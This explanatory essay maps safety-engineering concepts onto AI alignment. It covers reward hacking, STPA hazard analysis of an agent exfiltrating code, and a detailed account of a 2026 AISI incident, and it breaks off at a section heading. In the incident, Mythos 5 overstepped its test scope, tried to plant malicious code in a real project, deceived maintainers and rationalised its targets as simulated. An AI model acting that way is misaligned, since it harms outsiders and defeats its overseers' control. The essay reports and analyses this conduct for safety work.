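# Safety engineering and AI alignment: shared concepts under different names

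## Two research communities and the words they use

Safety engineering is the discipline of finding and reducing the ways an engineered system can cause harm. Safety engineers work on aircraft, reactors, medical devices and the software inside them. AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system's behaviour, and any goals it has, match what its developers or users intend. Most alignment researchers study machine-learned systems, especially frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. People in both fields want to know when a complicated machine can be trusted, but the fields developed mostly separately, so researchers often use different terms for the same idea and use some terms for two quite different ideas.

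### Where each community came from

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) traces traditional safety engineering to around 1950, when engineers had to deal with the risks of space flight and new military equipment. Early analyses dealt with failures such as a structure giving way or a chemical process overheating out of control. Methods for software followed in the 1980s. Self-driving vehicles and other autonomous machines later drew attention to systems that can be dangerous even when they work exactly as designed.

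Computer engineers came to the subject through unreliable hardware. Parts in the first electronic computers were so unreliable that builders duplicated units and compared the results, or triplicated them and took a vote. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* (2001), by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, finds the idea in an 1834 article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine, which recommended using separate computers and different methods. Two professional committees, founded in 1970 and 1980, helped turn such practices into a shared vocabulary. Their members produced seven position papers in 1982, a synthesis in 1985 and a book in 1992, in English and four other languages. They settled on the name "dependability" for the property of delivering service that can justifiably be trusted. It covers reliability, availability, safety and several related attributes. Avižienis and colleagues had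 in mind systems such as cash dispensers, satellites, aircraft, nuclear plants and radiation therapy machines.

Engineers in this older community publish in journals such as *Reliability Engineering & System Safety* and record much of what they know in standards such as DO-178C for aircraft software and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. They look largely for causal evidence. In a fault tree analysis, an engineer starts from a dangerous event and works down to the combinations of component failures that could produce it. A failure modes and effects analysis starts from the ways a component can fail and works up to the effects on the system. Tests, code reviews and measured failure rates support the claim that the dangerous paths are rare enough. The more harm a system could do, the more independent its reviewers generally have to be.

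Alignment research is much younger. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) credits *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) with setting the field's early technical agenda. The 2016 paper dealt with harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. Nick Bostrom, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and others wrote more theoretical work about future systems that might outthink people and pursue goals in conflict with theirs. Researchers now also train, test and analyse existing language models. The field's evidence therefore includes arguments about how a very capable agent would behave, demonstrations in small learning systems, benchmark scores, attempts by testers to provoke harmful output, and studies of the computations inside a model.

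Much AI alignment research appears as preprints, on the Alignment Forum discussion site, or in safety documents that AI companies publish. The sources McDermid and colleagues cite are fairly typical of the two fields. Those on traditional safety are mainly journal articles, standards and handbooks, while those on frontier AI include preprints, a book for general readers, a government report and a company web page.

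The two sides also differ in how much evidence is enough. A safety engineer may have to show that a system fails dangerously no more than once in a million operations or hours. McDermid and colleagues noted in January 2025 that jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards) succeeded tens of percent of the time in evaluations of language models. They did not call this rate unacceptable, because a successful jailbreak is not yet an accident and its importance depends on what people use the model for. They also knew of nobody who had proposed an underlying safety science for frontier AI, comparable to the way safety engineers trace causes from fault to harm.

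### The basic terms

A syringe pump, which feeds a drug into a patient at a set rate, can illustrate several of the older terms. Suppose a programmer gets the conversion from micrograms to milligrams wrong. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) would call the bad line of code a *fault*, the presumed cause of an error. The fault lies dormant as long as nurses enter doses in milligrams. Once somebody enters micrograms, the pump's memory holds a wrong rate. That is an *error*, a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A built-in dose limit might catch the error and prevent a failure. Otherwise the patient receives the wrong dose, and this departure from correct service is the *failure*. The pump's failure is in turn a fault in the larger system that relies on it.

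Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against a system's function, meaning what people intend it to do, rather than against the written description of that function. A pump can therefore follow its specification exactly and still fail its users, in which case the fault lies in the specification.

Some engineers use these words differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows a software engineering standard in which an error may be a human action and a fault is the manifestation of that error in the software. The programmer's slip is then the error and the bad line of code is the fault, which reverses the first two links of the chain. Ladkin (2015) was asked on a mailing list whether the 2004 taxonomy was still useful, and answered yes in *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*. He added, with a smiley, that whether anything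 better had come along depended on what one thought of the vocabulary in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics.

A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. For the pump, a wrong dosage rate is a hazard whatever its cause. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a wrong rate that kills one patient in a million is a different risk from one that makes a patient briefly sick every day. In Khlaaf's example, the hazard is that a language model produces text with a bias that disproportionately harms or benefits some groups. She expresses the risk by rating the severity as critical and the likelihood as somewhere between one in a thousand and one in ten. These figures illustrate the method and were not measured.

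*Verification* means checking that a system meets its requirements, and *validation* means checking that the requirements are the right ones. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference on AI safety, phrases these as the questions "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?" *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of an autopilot that has to hold an aircraft's altitude within a certain range. Verification establishes that the autopilot stays within the range. Validation checks, among other things, whether the safety requirements deal with every hazard, such as the nose of the aircraft pitching down when no one has commanded it.

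*Probability of failure on demand* is the chance that a system fails when it is needed. The measure suits equipment that sits idle most of the time. If an emergency valve fails to close in one emergency out of a thousand, its probability of failure on demand is 0.001. If emergencies happen once every ten years on average, the valve will fail in an emergency about once every 10,000 years.

In AI research, the word *alignment* does not specify whose intentions count. Suppose a travel assistant is meant to find the cheapest flight but instead books with an airline that pays its developer a commission. The assistant is misaligned with its user but may be fully aligned with its developer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that some writers instead measure a system against the values of society at large. Song and colleagues include intended goals and values in their definition but note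 that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour.

*Specification gaming* means satisfying the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a coding agent rewarded for each test its program passes might learn to rewrite the tests so that any program passes. When the objective is a training reward, as it is here, researchers call this *reward hacking*. Under the 2004 taxonomy, it looks like the result of a specification fault, since the agent satisfied the objective as written. Writers who have tried to fit it into safety engineering classify it differently. Harding and Kirk-Giannini see research on badly specified rewards as a form of hazard identification. McDermid and colleagues compare reward hacking to the "physics of failure", a general mechanism of failure that an analyst still has to make specific to each application.

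### What "safety" means on each side

Bloomfield and Rushby, who have worked on critical systems for decades, summarize the classical distinction between safety and security. Safety concerns harm that the system may do to its environment, while security concerns harm that the environment may do to the system. A pump that overdoses a patient is unsafe, and one that lets an intruder alter its settings is insecure. An insecure pump can also become unsafe if the intruder sets a lethal dose. The dependability researchers instead distinguish the two by their attributes, defining safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, and security as the combination of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

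Bloomfield and Rushby observe that "safety" in AI is an umbrella term for a wide range of harms. The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment backed by 33 governments, includes malicious use under it. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) objects to this looseness and proposes that "safety" cover unintentional failures and "security" cover deliberate attacks. The classical distinction depends on the direction of harm instead, so the two classify an important case differently. If someone persuades a chatbot to help build a weapon, the classical distinction makes this a safety problem because the harm flows from the system into the world, but the 2025 proposal makes it a security problem because someone intended the harm. "Security" is also used in two senses. *AI Security Priorities* finds it applied both to protecting AI systems from cyber threats and to the national security implications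 of advanced AI.

Researchers also disagree about which harms belong to AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the field should cover any research aimed at reducing harm from AI, including harm from bias or loss of privacy. They say that many researchers in practice confine it to catastrophes that future systems might cause. Their evidence is how people and organisations describe their own work, such as an influential paper that defines the field with an "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Such descriptions show what a community emphasises when it introduces its work, but they are weaker evidence of what its members work on from day to day. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also reject the view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, because it would exclude work that reduces harm by other means, such as philosophical work on alignment or proposals for licensing.

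Khlaaf, writing from an engineering perspective, denies that alignment is a kind of safety. She argues that a statement of what a system should do to satisfy people's intentions is a system requirement, and that a value-aligned system is one that meets such a requirement. Safety concerns the harm the system may still cause when it does so. In her example of a self-driving car, "get into the correct lane before a turn" is a system requirement. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. An alignment researcher might answer that any sensible intention already includes not hurting other people. Khlaaf's reply is that good intentions do not remove the need for a risk assessment, because a complex system can do harm while it meets a well-meant specification.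 This is a strong reply to anyone who treats alignment as sufficient for safety, but a weaker one to those who see alignment as one necessary part of the job.

The difficulty is easy to see in Chinese, where one word, *anquan*, means both safety and security. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), opens with the UK's AI Safety Institute. The government announced it in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, giving more prominence to national security and criminal misuse. The usual Chinese translation uses *anquan* in both names, so the change is lost. The problem is worse in technical phrases such as "safety-security co-assurance", a method for coordinating two kinds of review, which becomes "*anquan*-*anquan* co-assurance".

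Zhao's main worry is that if review documents call both safety and security problems *anquan*, reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete and never demand an analysis of possible attackers. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its automated vehicle has a safeguard for every dangerous scenario it has identified. An attacker who can get round the signature check on software updates could invalidate that safety claim by installing an update that changes how the vehicle perceives the road. The scenario is plausible but hypothetical, and Zhao cites no real review that went wrong this way. As a modest remedy, Zhao proposes that researchers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao*, a word familiar from diplomacy and public protection, for security, while laws and standards keep their official titles. Zhao answers the objection that the older usage is too entrenched to change by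 arguing that new papers and textbooks can begin with both terms side by side, and that *anbao* will die out if it doesn't help.

### Upstream and downstream safety

Much of the confusion is over what exactly people are calling safe. McDermid and colleagues use *downstream* for the safety of a system in a particular application, and *upstream* for the safety of a general-purpose model before anyone has settled on an application. Engineers insist on context because the same machine can have different hazards in different places and need different controls. In a care home, for example, a humanoid robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they come near.

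Upstream work starts from what a model can do. Developers assess whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or escape human control, and they repeat the assessment as the model changes. They consider more than the physical harms that safety engineers have traditionally focused on. Specialists in critical systems tend to find this approach incomplete. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software by itself, because the hazards are all in the environment where the software will run. Even a simple component, with far fewer possible uses than a language model, can be hard to judge out of context. When one of the York researchers advised on an electric motor for vehicles, the analysis had to allow for a motor at each wheel, a single motor on the rear axle, and several other arrangements.

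Still, some dangers do not depend on the application. If thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, they can use it however they like. McDermid and colleagues accept this and liken such dangers to what aircraft engineers call "particular risks". The standard example is an engine that bursts and throws out fragments, which can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines all at once. They also want upstream and downstream work to inform each other. Upstream researchers know, for example, that a model may do badly when conditions differ from those in its training data. A downstream engineer could then ask whether a car trained in France will read German road signs correctly and from far enough away. McDermid and colleagues call the scheme speculative. Like Khlaaf, Bloomfield and Rushby, they come from the safety and assurance side, so their translations show how alignment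 work looks to a safety engineer, which may not be how alignment researchers see it.

### Three ways in which terms can be related

Sometimes two terms name the same idea. This has happened even within the dependability community. Avižienis and colleagues compared dependability with "high confidence", "survivability" and "trustworthiness", and judged all four concepts "essentially equivalent in their goals". They complained that supposedly new concepts kept appearing for old means and threats. McDermid and colleagues give an example that spans the two communities. Car makers use "safety of the intended functionality" when they ask whether a vehicle is safe if nothing in it breaks. Some AI researchers argue from "trustworthiness" when they claim that a model able to cause a catastrophe will not do so because it robustly behaves as intended. Both terms concern whether the intended behaviour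 is safe and reliable enough when nothing is broken.

Using one word for different ideas does more damage than using different words for one idea, because the difference is invisible in the text. To an engineer, "control" usually means managing a system's behaviour through feedback, as a thermostat does with a room. "AI control" means safety measures designed to work even if the model is acting against its operators. Song and colleagues use "control" for all monitoring and intervention after a system has been built, and note that an outside filter may count as part of the system or as a control on it, depending on where one draws the system's boundary. "Model" also has more than one meaning. Bloomfield and Rushby use it for a simplified description that engineers use to reason about a system, while in AI it means the trained program itself, which often lacks an adequate description.

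A third relation arises when one field borrows a word and changes its meaning. Khlaaf explains that in cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers adopted the term for probing a language model for harmful outputs, which they then try to train away. She thinks "boundary testing" or "stress testing" would describe this better, and warns that a borrowed name can suggest a rigour that the new practice lacks. The meaning may have changed less than she suggests. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe AI red teaming as an exercise in which testers play ill-intentioned users under conditions close to real deployment. This keeps the idea of a simulated adversary, although the exercise now tests the model instead of the organisation's defenders. A borrowed term can also keep most of its meaning. A safety case is a structured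 argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use, and AI researchers openly adapted it from safety engineering.

Resemblance alone does not show whether one field borrowed from the other. An earlier date in one field means the other could have borrowed from it, but only citations or the authors' own statements show that it did. In the table, "by" before a year means the term was already in use that year, though someone may have coined it much earlier. Terms listed as one idea serve the same broad purpose in both fields but may differ considerably in detail.

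| Term in the older field | Term in AI | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Specification fault (by 2004) | Specification gaming, reward hacking (by 2016) | Different words, one idea |
| Safety of the intended functionality (by 2020) | Trustworthiness argument (by 2024) | Different words, one idea |
| Operational profile (by 2004) | Deployment distribution, distributional shift (by 2016) | Different words, one idea |
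| Guard, software monitor (by 2004) | Guardrail (by 2025) | Different words, one idea |
| Integrity level (1990s) | Capability threshold (by 2024) | Different words, one idea |
| Safe state, fail-safe system (by 2004) | Corrigibility (by 2015) | Different words, one idea |
| Safety (about 1950) | AI safety (by 2016) | One word, different ideas |
| Control, as feedback (by 1950) | AI control (by 2023) | One word, different ideas |
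| Red teaming in cybersecurity (by the 2000s) | Red teaming of language models (by 2022) | Borrowed, meaning changed |
| Safety case (by 1998) | Safety case for frontier AI (by 2024) | Borrowed, meaning largely kept |

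## Wrong requirements and wrong objectives

A system can do harm because its builders asked for the wrong thing or because they built something other than what they asked for. Engineers of critical systems check for these mistakes separately, and some in aviation blame accidents entirely on wrong requirements. Alignment researchers similarly distinguish choosing a bad training objective from ending up with a model that has learned something other than the chosen objective. However, a machine-learned system lacks one of the documents that the engineers' distinction depends on.

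### From environment to assurance case

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the traditional process for critical systems in eight simplified steps, with an autopilot as their main example.

1. *Environment.* Engineers describe the world in which the system will work. For an autopilot this includes the aircraft, the weather, the people it deals with, and the sensors, along with how they fail and how often.
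2. *System requirements.* They state what the system should achieve in that world, such as keeping the aircraft's altitude within a certain range, but not how.
3. *Hazard analysis.* They look for circumstances in which the environment and the requirements together could lead to harm.
4. *Safety requirements.* They set limits on what the system may do and how often it may fail. In a civil aircraft, for example, no single fault may bring about a catastrophe.
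5. *Requirements validation.* They check whether the safety requirements eliminate or reduce every hazard.
6. *System specification.* They write down how the system will work.
7. *Implementation and verification.* They build the system and establish that the specification and the finished product satisfy the safety requirements.
8. *Assurance case.* They argue that the other steps justify the top safety claim, so that someone can decide whether to let the system into service.

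The process is iterative. A designer who adds equipment to put out fires in the electronics then has to consider the hazards of that equipment failing. A programmer who notices something dangerous reports it to the systems engineers, who may add a new safety requirement and repeat the validation.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure of step 7. This is surprising, because the verification methods are quite elementary. Engineers mainly review the code, run automated checks on it and test it, and they use very little mathematical proof. The work is slow and expensive, but the industry knows how to do it. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute all modern aircraft failures to step 5, and add that such a failure may also reflect problems in the earlier steps or in the organisation as a whole.

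The Boeing 737 MAX, which had two fatal crashes, is an example. Its flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air was too steep. MCAS relied on one sensor, and nobody had addressed how likely a fault in that sensor was or what hazards it would create. The rule against catastrophic single faults should have excluded this design, but it helps only if somebody has recognised that the fault could be catastrophic.

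The claim about validation is partly true by definition. If a system meets its written requirements and still causes a crash, the requirements must have been wrong or incomplete. The claim that no accident came from a failure of verification is more informative, because a coding mistake could have brought an aircraft down. Bloomfield and Rushby cite long experience and give only one example, so the claim is best read as the judgment of two industry veterans.

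### Outer and inner alignment

Developers cannot write down everything people want from a model, so they train it on a substitute, such as a reward for every test its code passes or for answers that human raters prefer. *Outer alignment* means that this training objective (R) matches what people want (U). *Inner alignment* means that the goal the model learns (G) matches the training objective.

The coding agent that rewrites its tests is an example of a failure of outer alignment, because rewriting them earned reward. Inner alignment could fail in a robot that is rewarded for reaching the exit of a maze. If every exit in training has a green door, the robot may learn to head for green doors. It would still collect full reward during training, and the mistake would appear only in a building where the green door belongs to a cupboard.

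Outer alignment corresponds roughly to validation, because both require comparing a written target with what people need. Checking the system against the target can't replace that comparison. Inner alignment corresponds roughly to verification, because both concern whether the resulting system meets the target, which may itself be fine. The resemblance isn't evidence that either field borrowed from the other, since anyone who writes down an objective and then builds something to meet it can go wrong at either step.

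The correspondence breaks down at step 6. An autopilot's specification describes how the autopilot will work, and engineers can compare the code with it line by line. A trained model has no such document. The training objective is a rule for scoring behaviour, and the developer's published guidelines describe what the model should do, but neither describes the mechanism inside. Khlaaf writes that the design of a machine-learned model determines how it learns, but not what it learns. An engineer can read an autopilot's code to see why it passed its tests, but the maze robot's developer has a perfect score and a large table of numbers, which fit "go to the exit" and "go to the green door" equally well.

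Another, smaller mismatch is that a training objective is a means of producing behaviour, whereas a requirement is a standard for judging it. A developer might use a reward that nobody would accept as a requirement and still get a good model, if the difference between R and G happened to cancel the difference between U and R. Nobody would certify an aircraft on the basis of such a coincidence, but because it can happen, a bad reward does not prove that the resulting model is bad.

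Bloomfield and Rushby reach a similar diagnosis from the engineering side. They find steps 6 and 7 difficult for AI systems in general, because nobody has strong knowledge of how a learned system operates in a particular instance. For general-purpose models, they find steps 1 to 5 difficult too, because the developer does not know the application. They conclude that application developers must carry out steps 1 to 5, and ask which general claims about a model would be most useful to those developers. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argues that nobody could write a specification for a general AI at all.

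Aviation's good record in verification therefore does not carry over to AI. Aviation engineers can focus mostly on requirements because they have a dependable, if tedious, way of checking that a product meets them. Alignment researchers have to get the requirements right and also find a way to check that a system meets them. One proposal, "guaranteed safe AI", is meant to provide that check with a formal safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome it as an exception but find that it covers only steps 1, 4 and 7. It lacks hazard analysis, requirements validation and an overall assurance case, which they consider the hardest and most failure-prone parts of the process.

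### Hazard analysis and threat models

Bloomfield and Rushby say that writing and validating good safety requirements is extremely difficult, and that analysing hazards is even harder. Many older methods of hazard analysis start with a component that breaks, whereas STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), associated with the engineer Nancy Leveson, starts with control. Its premise is that accidents happen when something fails to keep a system's behaviour within safe limits, which can happen even if every component works. *Control* here means any constraint or command, so the term is broader than it is in "AI control".

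Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a scenario from a published sketch of an AI control safety case. An AI company lets a language-model agent run research experiments on its internal code, without knowing whether the agent is trustworthy. The company worries that the agent will smuggle valuable code out. Mylius went through STPA's four stages:

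1. He listed the losses that the company wants to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. From six losses he picked the unauthorised loss of intellectual property, and from 18 hazards he picked the agent sending sensitive data to outsiders. Turning the hazard round gives a constraint: the agent must not send sensitive data to outsiders.
2. He drew the control structure, showing who or what can give commands to whom and what feedback comes back. It includes software, such as a weaker but trusted model that looks for suspicious work, and people, such as an auditor and the team that runs the safeguards.
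3. He looked for *unsafe control actions*, which are commands that lead to a hazard in some particular context. For each command, the analyst asks what would happen if it never came, if it came when it should not, if it came at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and if it lasted too long or not long enough.
4. He explored *loss scenarios*, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about.

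For example, the team might fail to order a shutdown of the agent while code is leaking, order one when nothing has leaked, order it too late, or keep the agent switched off long after solving the problem. Mylius took the late shutdown to the fourth stage, where a loss scenario might be that the alarm went to someone without the authority to stop the agent. He also took forward a memory reset that does not work, an audit that approves malicious work as trustworthy, and an agent that stores notes in ordinary files so that they survive a reset.

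Mylius finds that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. The published safety frameworks of AI companies mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but he found no systematic method in them for identifying hazards. He suggests using STPA to check the coverage of a company's model evaluations and emergency procedures, and expects its regular structure to let language models take over more of the work. He demonstrates STPA on a hypothetical scenario, so his study doesn't measure how many more hazards it would find than a good workshop. The most concrete evidence he cites comes from ordinary software. Two Google engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to one of the company's services and found several defects. Finding these defects early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

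Mylius openly follows a handbook that Leveson wrote with John Thomas in 2018. He cites several earlier proposals and applications of STPA for AI, including a 2025 paper by Ayvali on the wider process of developing AI.

Alignment researchers more often begin with a *threat model*, an account of how an AI system might come to cause serious harm. Anthropic gives one for its model Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model has powerful means of action inside an organisation and uses them to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes later harm more likely, for instance by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the same model, lists evidence about its training, possible sources of misalignment, and relevant abilities such as keeping secrets and reasoning in ways people cannot read.

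The term "threat model" comes from security, where the threat is usually an attacker outside the system. In an alignment threat model, the threat is a component of the system, and the analyst asks what it might try to do and whether it is capable of doing it. In STPA, the analyst asks the same four questions about the agent, a tired auditor and a badly timed reset. The two approaches can inform each other. Mylius assumed that his list of hazards came from an existing threat model, and used STPA to find which human and technical controls could fail to stop those hazards. Safety engineers normally record such findings in a hazard log, which later supports the safety case.

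### Khlaaf's criticisms and a reply

Khlaaf recommended STPA in a March 2023 paper that she did not post as a preprint until June 2026. She mainly complained that AI researchers had taken words and techniques from safety engineering without the surrounding process. Because she regards alignment with human values as a system requirement, she thinks that treating it as a safety measure lets developers point out that the system does what they intended and avoid asking whom that intention might hurt. She also objects to developers who put a person somewhere in the process, for example to label data, and then call the system inherently aligned.

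In the notation above, her point is that a safety problem could remain even if U, R and G all match. A company may want a model that finds software vulnerabilities quickly, and may get exactly that. But the model's work could still endanger the software's owners if the company didn't include their interests in U.

Her second criticism concerns methods from hardware. Failure modes and effects analysis works well for parts that wear out or break at random, because engineers know what each part should do and how long it lasts on average. But if two software processes change the same piece of data in the wrong order, the cause is in the design and remains until someone changes it. Analyzing each component for random failures will miss such causes, as well as problems that arise when sound components interact. Khlaaf thinks machine-learned models make matters worse, because they are larger, their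 outputs vary, and many techniques that give engineers confidence in ordinary software, such as formal verification, do not transfer to them. She still wants developers to use those techniques on the ordinary code around a model. In one case she cites, a numerical error in such code caused uncontrolled acceleration.

The criticism is fair when someone assigns a language model a failure rate as though it were a relay, but failure rates can still be meaningful for models. A design fault causes failures only on some inputs, so its failure rate depends on how often those inputs occur, which changes with how the model is used.

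Khlaaf's own proposal accounts for this dependence on use by borrowing the *operational design domain* from automated driving, where it means the conditions under which a vehicle should work properly, such as motorways in clear weather. For an AI system, she would specify the application, the people involved, the system's interfaces with data and users, the groups it might treat unfairly, and the assets at stake. The developer would then assess the risks separately for each intended use. A large gap remains because her method needs the likelihood of each hazard, but she says that estimating it is beyond the paper's scope.

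Alignment researchers reply that optimisation makes gaps in requirements more likely to be exploited, a point that applies to hazard analysis as a whole. An ordinary component encounters a gap only when circumstances lead it there. MCAS, for example, did not search for sensor faults. An optimising component tries many ways of reaching its objective, and its search will tend to find a forbidden route if that route is the easiest and nobody has blocked it. Suppose that only one plan in a million exploits a certain gap. A system that picks a single plan at random will almost never use the gap. A system that draws a million plans independently has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or about 63 percent, of drawing at least one that exploits it, and it will choose that plan if it scores best. Real agents do not draw plans at random, but the calculation shows how a search can find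 a gap even when very few plans exploit it.

Evidence for this kind of search is now common. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported on 21 July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of models' hacking abilities. Safety engineers have some defence against the argument, because they have always had to deal with people who look for shortcuts. Bloomfield and Rushby remind analysts to consider how people adapt to a system and use it in imaginative ways that its designers did not intend. An optimising model poses the same problem, and it can try far more alternatives than a human operator can.

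### One incident in two vocabularies

On 28 July 2026, a week after AISI reported the cheating, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. In 122 runs, the institute had asked seven models to break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, lists 19 actions, across 10 of the runs, that were outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive the people who could approve it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

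A safety engineer would look first at the test. As with the 737 MAX, the equipment largely worked as its designers had specified. AISI had given the agents open internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It did not anticipate that the agents would direct actions at real people. In terms of the eight steps, the description of the environment included the internet as a source of tools but left out the people on it, so the hazard analysis missed the danger to them and no safety requirement covered it. AISI had accepted the risk of open access for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the task description also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules.

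STPA also draws attention to timing. The out-of-scope behaviour took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI had general security monitoring but did not monitor the evaluation as it ran, so the command to stop came late, although staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alarm. One agent also left public messages telling other agents how to reuse accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. Mylius had imagined a similar case, in which an agent's notes survive a memory reset. An analyst who had asked how information could pass between supposedly separate runs might have thought of this route, though that is easy to say in hindsight.

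AISI had not told the agents to stay away from outsiders, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. Khlaaf's criticism seems to fit this case closely, since the testers relied on a model's presumed good intentions instead of a safety requirement. Bloomfield and Rushby had made a general complaint about safety frameworks that reduce risk by adjusting the model, which they compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

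The same facts can also be read as misconduct by the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs, and the other five models in none of their combined 44. The runs were not identical, and a weaker model may have behaved well because it couldn't do otherwise, but differences this large suggest that the test set-up was not the only cause. Anthropic itself judged the behaviour severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, a commentary in the newsletter Transformer, argues that the models in this and similar incidents clearly did not do what their developers intended.

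Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated characters. If it had simply been mistaken, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They either let the model continue, with simulated responses to everything it did, or asked it directly about the situation. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no added information to all 16 pieces.

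With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still gave such answers but continued the attack in every run, so the facts about the victim made no visible difference to whether it attacked. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs. These results give some support to both readings. A one-line instruction might well have prevented the July incident, but an engineer would not accept a safety measure that fails 12 percent of the time, and a model that needs the instruction after acknowledging the harm is not well aligned.

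In the dependability researchers' chain of fault, error and failure, the false statement that the maintainer was simulated looks like the error. Yet the failure persisted after the experimenters had supplied the correct information, so the false statement may have been more of an excuse than a cause. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 argued, for example, that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have one. The experimenters identified 15 types of plainly invalid argument, all in favour of the maintainer being simulated. This suggests motivated reasoning, but the maintainer was real, and one would expect arguments for the truth to be invalid less often anyway.

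Mythos 5 was the worst case, but when the researchers built 100 new scenarios and ran eight models through them, six sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, never continued the attack in the replayed incident. The researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspects that its alignment is being tested, in which case it could behave worse outside tests.

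It is unclear whether this was a failure of outer or inner alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that arrive at whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. If training rewarded finished tasks regardless of how the model finished them, the objective was wrong. If the reward penalised such attacks and the model behaved well in training, what it learned did not carry over to long, difficult tasks. The gap between its answers and its actions hints at uneven learning, but the researchers describe their evidence on causes as indirect. Unlike an aircraft investigator, who would have a specification to read, they had no detailed information about the training.

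| Part of the incident | In safety engineering | In alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Open internet access, with no rule about outsiders | Missed hazard, missing safety requirement | Instructions that left out part of what the testers wanted |
| Task description that made the task look impossible | Specification fault | Pressure towards specification gaming |
| Statements that the maintainer was simulated | Error, or a symptom of another fault | Motivated reasoning |
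| Attack continued after correction | Failure of a component, with no barrier behind it | Misalignment, outer or inner |
| Maintainer refused the code | Last remaining barrier, outside the testers' control | Human oversight |

The two readings do not line up with the organisations' interests. AISI, which ran the test, named its own choices among the causes. Anthropic, which built the model, first said that a broader conversation was needed about how to evaluate capable agents safely, in a statement included in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). It later published the harsher assessment of its own model.

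The readings lead to different repairs. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during each run and a review of AISI's test design. AISI had paused its riskiest evaluations and resumed most of its work after making these changes. In its October account of the alignment investigation, AISI (2026) maintains that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, and treats alignment as an additional matter. According to the Transformer commentary, barriers are unlikely to be enough, because more capable models will be harder to monitor and contain. Repairing the model is harder for now because nobody has established what went wrong in its training. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that researchers with access to the training process investigate this.

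## What testing can and cannot show about rare failures

A model that behaves well in all 25 runs of an experiment, such as the replay of the AISI incident, might still attack in one run out of nine. A model with that failure rate has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 25 runs without an attack. Safety engineers worked out decades ago how many tests without a failure it takes to rule out a given failure rate, and for the most critical systems the number was too large to be practical. Alignment researchers now face the same problem with behaviour that is too rare to show up in an evaluation but likely to show up among billions of queries.

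### The zero-failure bound

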